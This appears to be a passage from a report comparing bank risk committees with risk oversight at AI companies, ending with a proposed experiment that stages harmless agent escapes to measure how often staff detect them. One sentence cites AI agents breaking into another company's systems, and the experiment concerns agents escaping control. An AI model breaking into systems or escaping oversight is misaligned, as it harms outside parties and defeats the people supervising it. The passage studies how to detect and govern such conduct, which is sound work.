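| Supervisors | Regular inspections, with examiners based inside the largest banks | Mostly company reports and requests for information |

Probably the most serious difference between banks and AI companies is that AI companies lack measured losses. A bank's committee can compare last year's forecast of bad loans with what happened and see whether its risk officer was too optimistic. An AI company that estimates the chance of a catastrophic attack may get such feedback too late or never.

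Evidence from banks could understate or overstate how much a risk committee would achieve at an AI company. Capital rules and supervisors already restrain banks, so a committee may add less at a bank than it would at an AI company. But supervisors can also make managers take a committee seriously, and a committee at an AI company without that support might achieve less than one at a bank.

The studies also measure risk mainly by losses to the bank and its shareholders. A risk officer who is good at protecting the share price might pay too little attention to harm to outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the immediate victim was another company.

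AI companies could produce better evidence about detection by running experiments on themselves. Suppose a company stages 40 harmless escapes by agents and its staff catch 20. It then gives the security team a direct line to someone who can stop a run, stages 40 comparable escapes, and staff catch 32. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a single company could learn more from this experiment than from comparing the whole industry. The experiment also avoids the detection trap, because the company knows how many escapes it staged.

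The company would have to assign the escapes to the old and new arrangements at random, over the same period, to rule out that staff had improved with practice. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of escape the testers had thought of.
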